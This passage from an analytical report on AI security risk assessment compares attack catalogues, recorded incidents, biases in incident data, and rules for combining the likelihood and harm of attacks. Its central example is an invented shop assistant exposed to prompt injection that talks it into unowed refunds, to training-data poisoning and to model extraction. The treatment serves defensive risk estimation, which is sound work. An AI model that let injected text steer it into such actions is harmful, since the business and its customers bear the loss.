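The eight incidents from 2022 show how loose the definition can be. Two describe researchers using stickers on a road to mislead a Tesla, and may well be the same experiment. In another, criminals cloned a company director's voice for a $35 million bank fraud. Two are online influence campaigns that used false accounts, and one is a drone attack on fighters in Libya. The study found no model involved in the theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by software on a blockchain. Criminals appear to have evaded a deployed model in only one of the eight incidents, in which poachers got past a South African park's high-tech security and killed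 four rhinos.

### Overlap with the catalogues

None of the 12 incidents in the extended study were among the 26 ATLAS cases. The two sets did share some techniques, but the extended study included only incidents that matched a catalogue. The other 236 search results could be accidents, ordinary crimes or attacks that no catalogue describes, so the studies can't show what share of real attacks ATLAS covers.

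The techniques that recur depend heavily on the source. These counts come from the techniques that Tidjon and Khomh assigned to each case:

| Technique | Research papers (14) | Incidents (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting inputs to fool a model | 12 | 2 |
| Evading a model | 8 | 3 |
| Extracting a model through queries | 3 | 0 |
| Setting up false accounts | 0 | 2 |

Both incidents with crafted inputs are the Tesla experiments, so in this small sample no criminal used the technique that dominates the papers.

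Tidjon and Khomh report that the most common tactic is preparing an attack on the model, for instance by crafting inputs or training a substitute. They say it occurs 30 times across 89 scenarios, but their table of tactics covers only 37, so the share is 81%, not 34%. All 14 research papers include this tactic, compared with four of the eight incidents. Tidjon and Khomh cite seven cases of one of the most common sequences (preparing the attack, evading defences, causing harm), and all seven are research papers. A system owner who took these frequencies as likelihoods would mostly be measuring what researchers like to study.

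ATLAS cases aren't all malicious either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed "real-world" attacks, most of them from ATLAS, and found that academics had carried out some without malice, including some against live products. It is unclear who would repeat such an attack for gain. In the 2022 study's cases, Microsoft staff attacked the company's Azure service, Palo Alto Networks researchers evaded a detector of malicious domain names, and a Berkeley group copied commercial translation models.

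ATLAS had 15 case studies in the 2022 study and 57 when EC-Council counted them in August 2026. Some of that growth may reflect more attacks, but some must come from more contributors and monthly releases. To estimate how often attackers strike, an owner would have to leave out the exercises and find out how many systems were exposed.

### What real attackers do

Much research on evasion concerns attackers who compute gradients to find small changes to an input that will fool a model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found no evidence of such attacks in the AI Incident Database. They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords.

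In July 2022 alone, a phishing detector was unsure about 9,000 pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's in-house red team, recounts that Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 of the suspicious pages by hand. The phishers had used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo, which are decades old and require no knowledge of the model.

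However, the sample consists of pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It would leave out any page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, which is the outcome a skilled attacker would aim for. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Their other two cases help explain why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and an attacker has to get past all of them without immediate feedback. A success rate measured against one model alone would overstate the chance of beating the whole system.

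The second case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, the faster method could be better, even though it would count as less efficient in most research papers.

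Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on attacks against machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time. A scoring method that takes its likelihoods from such papers, as FRAME does, has little information about which attacks are worth an attacker's effort.

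Later work has added little data on how often these attacks happen. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends that testers start with simple techniques, because real adversaries are more likely to try them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade systems that detect network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so the claim still depends on a search from 2022.

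This evidence mainly lowers the estimated likelihood of attacks that need a copy of the model or thousands of careful queries. It doesn't lower the estimate for prompt injection, because an attacker can write a malicious email without computing anything, much as a phisher can stretch a logo. Conventional flaws, such as the one in Langflow, are also attractive to attackers.

### What practitioners report

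In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the six most studied attacks with the way 271 practitioners use AI. They found that all six could apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more access than is common in real systems. The comparison helps in judging whether an attack is feasible with the access an attacker could get, but it doesn't give a base rate because it doesn't show how many attackers have tried.

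Asking organisations about past attacks has a different problem, which is that they may not have noticed them. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Such organisations are probably not equipped to notice attacks either, so their reports of "no incidents" are weak evidence that none occurred.

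### Why recorded incidents mislead

Some attacks are much easier to notice than others. A customer who gets a chatbot to insult its owner may post a screenshot, and a newspaper may pick it up. Someone who copies a model by querying it can look like any other customer. Companies also have reasons to keep an attack quiet. With invented numbers, the effect on a ranking could look like this:

| Attack | Real incidents | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
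|---|---|---|---|
| Making a chatbot insult customers | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Copying a model through queries | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

The first attack is a tenth as common as the second but appears three times as common, so CORTEX would give it the higher likelihood. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incidents are underreported and that incident databases cover some regions and industries better than others.

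Researchers favour attacks that are easy to reproduce and measure, so papers have their own bias. Combining papers with incident reports doesn't cancel the two biases. In the studies by Tidjon and his colleagues, the result depends on how many entries come from each source, and the share from papers rose from 14 of 89 to 55 of 93.

A new attack technique has no recorded incidents. Before the first attacks through tool descriptions, an estimate based on past incidents would have put their likelihood at zero. Estimates based on old incidents can also become too high once a provider has fixed a flaw, as with EchoLeak.

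### No incidents among 100 systems

A company can avoid some of these problems by using its own logs, because it knows how many systems it runs. But if it runs 100 similar assistants for a year and records no successful attacks, that record doesn't justify entering a likelihood of zero.

Let p be the chance that any one assistant suffers a successful attack within a year. If the attacks are independent and the company notices all of them, the chance of a year without incidents is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which such a year would happen only 5% of the time:

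(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The record is therefore compatible with a yearly rate of up to about 3%, a limit that can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of systems. At that rate, the company should expect around three successful attacks a year across its 100 assistants. At a rate of 1%, a year without incidents would occur 37% of the time, so a clean year is weak evidence against that rate.

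The 3% is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be far lower. It also depends on favourable assumptions. Changing them one at a time gives:

| Assumption | Upper limit for the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 100 independent assistants, every attack noticed | 3% |
| Only one successful attack in five noticed | 15% |
| Ten groups of ten, with every assistant in a group attacked together | 26% |
| The technique has existed for only one month | 30% |

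The third row matters for companies that run many copies of the same product. If all 100 assistants use the same model and instructions, an email that hijacks one may hijack them all. In the extreme case, where every successful attack hijacks all of them, the company has in effect observed one system for one year, and the upper limit is 95%.

The same calculation works for a survey at a single point in time. Kraishan's scanner found no openly poisoned tools in 14,353 MCP servers. If the scanner catches every such tool, the upper limit for the share of servers with such tools is 3 ÷ 14,353, or about 0.02%. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 0.04%.

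Lowering the limit for the assistants to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 assistant-years without a successful attack, or 30 years for this company. By then the models, the attackers and the assistants' permissions would all have changed. The company could learn more quickly by also logging failed attempts, which are likely to be more common. If it found 40 emails with planted instructions in a year, it would know that people were attacking the assistants, and it could replay those emails with a defence switched off to see how often they worked.

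## One system scored under different rules of combination

The methods described so far use different rules to combine several entries into one result. Applying each rule to the same system shows how much the estimate depends on the rule.

An invented online shop runs an assistant that answers customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The shop retrains the model every month on past conversations. Three catalogue entries match the assistant:

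| Entry | What the attacker does | Likelihood | Harm | Likelihood × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Talks the assistant into refunds nobody is owed | 0.60 | 5 | 3.00 |
| Poisoned training data | Plants conversations that teach the model false payment details | 0.15 | 9 | 1.35 |
| Model extraction | Copies the model's behaviour for a competitor | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 |

Likelihood here is the chance that the attack succeeds within a year. Each point of harm stands for a loss of $10,000, so adding the harms makes sense. Most scores in the earlier cases have no such unit.

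### Five results for the same assistant

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single risk | max(3.00, 1.35, 0.90) | 3.0 | Which listed attack is the greatest worry? |
| Sum | 3.00 + 1.35 + 0.90 | 5.25 | How much should the shop expect to lose in a year? |
| At least one success, if independent | 1 − 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.70 | 0.76 | How likely is it that some attack succeeds? |
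| Root mean square × log₁₀(N + 1) | 1.97 × 0.60 | 1.19 | How serious and how numerous are the entries? |
| Average | 5.25 ÷ 3 | 1.75 | How risky is a typical entry? |

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* uses the largest value in its attack trees, but for exploitability rather than risk. In their companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi also score each risk by its most likely path. ATAG, the attack graph for several agents, takes the highest value among routes to a goal. This rule's weakness is that an assistant with twenty other serious entries would get the same 3.0 as this one.

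Kumar and colleagues use both the sum and the root mean square rule for MCP servers. In the example, the sum can be read directly as an expected loss of $52,500 a year. Bitton and colleagues use the third rule for alternative routes to one goal, and Shapira and colleagues use it to join the digital and physical versions of one attack. The third rule ignores harm, so a copied model counts as much as a poisoned one.

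Other methods never produce a total. OWASP tells assessors not to average AIVSS scores across findings, because the scores rank findings but don't measure how far apart they are. Even when harms are measured in dollars, adding a vulnerability can lower the average. If the owner found a fourth, minor vulnerability with a risk of 0.15, the assistant's average would fall from 1.75 to 1.35.

Methods can disagree even when they only rank the entries. For a public chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues score prompt injection and training-data poisoning equally, at 0.756, and model extraction at 0.617. The first two tie because injection is rated 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, poisoning is rated 4 and 5, and the products are equal. A three-level matrix with equal bands, like the one Anbiaee and colleagues use, would also give both attacks on the shop's assistant a medium rating, although the expected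 loss from injection is more than twice that from poisoning.

### When attacks succeed together

The figure of 0.76 assumes that success in one attack doesn't change the chance of success in another. But attacks on the same system often share a cause. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that indirect prompt injection and poisoning of a knowledge base both depend on the system accepting unchecked material from third parties. Kumar and colleagues found that weaknesses in how a server handles the protocol often occur alongside weaknesses in its tools, resources and prompts. One attack can also help another. For example, someone who has copied the shop's model can test injections on the copy.

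If poisoning and extraction succeed only in years when injection also succeeds, the chance of at least one success is the chance of injection, 0.6. If the attacks instead tend to succeed in different years, that chance could be as high as 1, because the three likelihoods add up to 1.05.

A more realistic case lies between 0.6 and 0.76. Suppose the owner doesn't know whether the assistant's defences are weak or strong and considers both equally likely:

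| Defences | Injection | Poisoning | Extraction | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Strong | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Average of the two | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Each attack has the same overall likelihood as before, but the chance of at least one success is 0.67 instead of 0.76.

The sum stays at 5.25 in all these cases, because expected losses add up whether or not the attacks coincide, as long as the losses themselves don't overlap. But the chance of a very bad year does depend on how often the attacks coincide. All three succeed in 2.7% of years if they are independent, and in 15% of years if they succeed together as often as possible. Such a year costs $170,000, which a small shop might not survive even if it could survive the average loss.

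The attack graph and the attack trees also differ partly because they make different assumptions about dependence, so an owner who chooses between the methods is also choosing an assumption. For alternative attacks, the graph's formula is correct if the attacks are independent, while the trees' maximum is correct if the less likely attacks succeed only when the most likely one does. For required steps, the graph's product is correct if the steps are independent, while the trees' minimum is correct if the least likely step succeeds only when the others do. If an attacker had to copy the model before a successful injection, the graph would give 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the trees would give 0.3. The trees use CVSS exploitability values, which aren't probabilities, so this compares only the form of the rules.

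### Splitting one entry in two

Some catalogues list direct and indirect prompt injection separately. Suppose the owner switches to such a catalogue and gives both entries a likelihood of 0.6 and a harm of 5:

| Rule | One injection entry | Two injection entries |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single risk | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| At least one success, if independent | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| At least one success, if they succeed together | 0.60 | 0.60 |
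| Root mean square × log₁₀(N + 1) | 1.19 | 1.59 |

The sum rises by 57% although the assistant is the same, so the estimate depends on how finely the catalogue divides its subject. Real catalogues can produce much larger differences. Muhammad and colleagues list more than 120 distinct vulnerabilities in 29 groups, with five under prompt injection and four each under training-data poisoning and model extraction. If the shop's owner used those 13 entries and gave each the likelihood and harm of its group, the sum would be 24.0 and the chance of at least one success, assuming independence, would be 0.999.

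The obvious remedy is to divide the likelihood as well. If direct and indirect injection are independent and have a joint likelihood of 0.6, each has a likelihood of

1 − √0.4 = 0.37

The chance of at least one success then stays at 0.76, but the sum rises to 5.9 because it counts the harm twice in years when both succeed. The largest single risk falls from 3.0 to 1.8. If the owner split injection into three entries in the same way, each would have a risk of 1.32, and poisoning, at 1.35, would rank first. Splitting an entry therefore leaves the maximum unchanged only if every new entry keeps the full likelihood.

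Kumar and colleagues merge duplicate findings before counting them. Merging helps when two scanners report the same problem, but not when the catalogue has two entries for it. An owner can at least decide how detailed the catalogue's entries should be before scoring, for example one entry for each way of causing a loss, and use the same list for every system.

### A defence changes the order of priorities

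Suppose a filter lowers the likelihood of prompt injection from 0.6 to 0.2. Using the original three entries, the results are:

| Rule | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single risk | 3.0 | 1.35 | 55% |
| Sum | 5.25 | 3.25 | 38% |
| At least one success, if independent | 0.76 | 0.52 | 31% |
| At least one success, if they succeed together | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% |

The filter looks almost twice as effective under the maximum rule as under the rule for independent attacks. Prompt injection now has a risk of 1.0, below poisoning at 1.35 and just above extraction at 0.9. It stops ranking first when its likelihood falls below 0.27.

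The choice of rule also affects what to fix next. Under the maximum rule and the sum, the next target is poisoning, which has the largest remaining risk. Under the rule for at least one success, extraction is the better target, because removing it would lower the chance from 0.52 to 0.32, while removing poisoning would lower it only to 0.44. The sum suits an owner who cares about financial loss. The chance of at least one success is more useful to an owner who considers all breaches equally serious, perhaps because each one must be reported to a regulator.

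### Which rankings survive uncertain inputs

The likelihoods and harms are guesses, so the owner should see what happens when they change. These ranges are also invented, but none is unusually wide for this kind of estimate:

| Entry | Likelihood | Harm | Likelihood × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, no filter | 0.40–0.80 | 4–7 | 1.60–5.60 |
| Prompt injection, with filter | 0.10–0.40 | 4–7 | 0.40–2.80 |
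| Poisoned training data | 0.05–0.25 | 7–10 | 0.35–2.50 |
| Model extraction | 0.15–0.45 | 2–5 | 0.30–2.25 |

Each assessment has six inputs. Taking only the lowest and highest value of each gives 64 combinations, and the entry with the largest risk is:

| Largest risk | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 54 | 25 |
| Poisoned training data | 7 | 22 |
| Model extraction | 3 | 17 |

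Without the filter, the top priority is fairly stable, but the order of the other two is uncertain because poisoning outranks extraction in only 9 of the 16 combinations of their values. With the filter, no entry ranks first in even half of the combinations, so the finding that poisoning is now the main risk is not supported. These counts treat extreme values as the only possible ones, so they aren't probabilities.

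The totals are uncertain too. Without the filter, the sum could range from 2.25 to 10.35, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds could range from 0.52 to 0.92 if the attacks are independent.

None of this would have appeared with narrow ranges. If every input varies by at most 10%, as the likelihoods and impacts did in the simulation by Muhammad and colleagues, the original order never changes. The lowest possible risk for poisoning is then 1.094, just above the highest possible risk for extraction, 1.089.

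### Attacks missing from the list

Suppose the tool that looks up orders also has a flaw that lets a customer read another customer's details by changing the order number in a request. The owner doesn't know about the flaw and hasn't listed it. The flaw's likelihood is 0.4 and its harm is 8, so its risk is 3.2, more than any entry on the list.

Leaving the flaw out has the same effect as listing it with a likelihood of zero. A zero never changes the maximum of positive numbers, it adds nothing to a sum, and in the formula for at least one success it multiplies the rest by 1 − 0 = 1. With the flaw included, the maximum would be 3.2 instead of 3.0, the sum 8.45 instead of 5.25, and the probability of at least one success 0.86 instead of 0.76. So the results calculated without it are minimums, even if all the listed inputs are right.

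Muhammad and colleagues give each listed vulnerability points for the deployment, even if its likelihood is zero. Such a vulnerability can therefore count for more than a serious flaw that nobody has listed.

Shapira and colleagues designed FRAME's dataset so that software can add newly published attacks at regular intervals. These updates keep the success rates current, but FRAME can't score a new type of attack until somebody adds it to the separate map of conditions and harms.

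An owner can show the uncertainty by adding a range for unlisted attacks. If their likelihood could be between 0 and 0.4 and their harm is 8, the sum ranges from 5.25 to 8.45. The upper end is a guess, but the range shows readers that the list may be incomplete.

Attack teams can provide some evidence. The owner should give the testers a goal, such as obtaining another customer's order details, and not show them the catalogue. The share of their successful attacks that the list lacks is a rough measure of what it misses. Two teams working separately allow a further estimate, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 12 vulnerabilities, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is

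12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different vulnerabilities between them, so about four remain. This estimate assumes all the vulnerabilities are equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone to find, the teams' findings overlap more than they would otherwise, and the true number is higher.

The owner can also limit what the assistant may do, which reduces the harm from attacks nobody has thought of. Suppose the shop caps refunds and has the database release only the orders of the customer who is logged in. The harm from prompt injection falls from 5 to 2, and the harm from the unlisted flaw falls from 8 to 2:

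| Measure | Sum of listed risks | Sum including the unlisted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 8.45 |
| Filter against prompt injection | 3.25 | 6.45 |
| Limits on refunds and order access | 3.45 | 4.25 |

The filter is slightly better when only the listed risks are counted. The limits are much better once the unlisted flaw is included, but the owner can't see this in the estimate. Some methods undervalue limits even more. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* recognises controls that restrict the damage, such as narrowing the data an attacker can reach, but keeps each goal's impact fixed when it scores defences. OWASP's score for agents does change with some limits, such as fewer tools.

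### The cases side by side

None of the studies in this table checked its scores against later attacks on the systems it assessed. The last column lists the evidence each study does have.

| Case | Catalogue | Inputs | Rule | Output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public vulnerability records | CVE records | Eight CVSS answers per flaw | Adds exploitability and impact; keeps flaws separate | Score from 0 to 10 per flaw | Formula closely matches its maintainers' opinion; scorers often disagree |
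| Mansour Bahar and Wazan | 56 published attacks on language models | Ratings by three AI systems, with human checks | Applies four general schemes; keeps attacks separate | Three scores and a priority per attack | CVSS answers matched human ones for seven of nine older flaws |
| Bitton and colleagues | CVE records and rules for attacks on models | Facts about the network; difficulty and performance of attacks | Multiplies required steps; treats alternatives as independent | Risk per attack path | Eight experts agreed on weights (0.75); one invented network |
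| Shapira and colleagues | 78 attacks on models | 33 questions; published success rates | Multiplies conditions; treats digital and physical modes as independent | Ranked list, scores from 0 to 10 | Three experts approved rankings for six systems after seeing them |
| *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* | ATLAS, OWASP's list and conventional attacks | CVSS answers from comparable CVE records | Easiest alternative; hardest required step | Score from 0 to 10 per path | One representative healthcare design |
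| OWASP | Ten core risks for agents | CVSS 4.0 score; ten agent factors; threat and mitigation | Raises the CVSS score towards 10; keeps findings separate | Score from 0 to 10 per finding | Expert judgement and ten worked examples |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | Twelve protocol vulnerabilities | Protocol designs and typical use | Likelihood × impact on three levels | High, medium or low | Payment test of one vulnerability |
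| Kumar and colleagues | CWE and CAPEC | Code scans of 222 servers | Root mean square × logarithm of the count | Score from 0 to 100 per server | Scan results without an error rate |
| Shen and colleagues | 38 types of MCP threat | Impact, success rate, duration and ease | Weighted sum × multipliers, with a ceiling | Score from 0 to 10 per threat | Correct classification of one known incident |
| Muhammad and colleagues | 29 groups of AI incidents | Incident ranks, impact and five deployment ratings | Weighted sum; keeps groups separate | Score from 0 to 1 per group | Simulation with narrow ranges |
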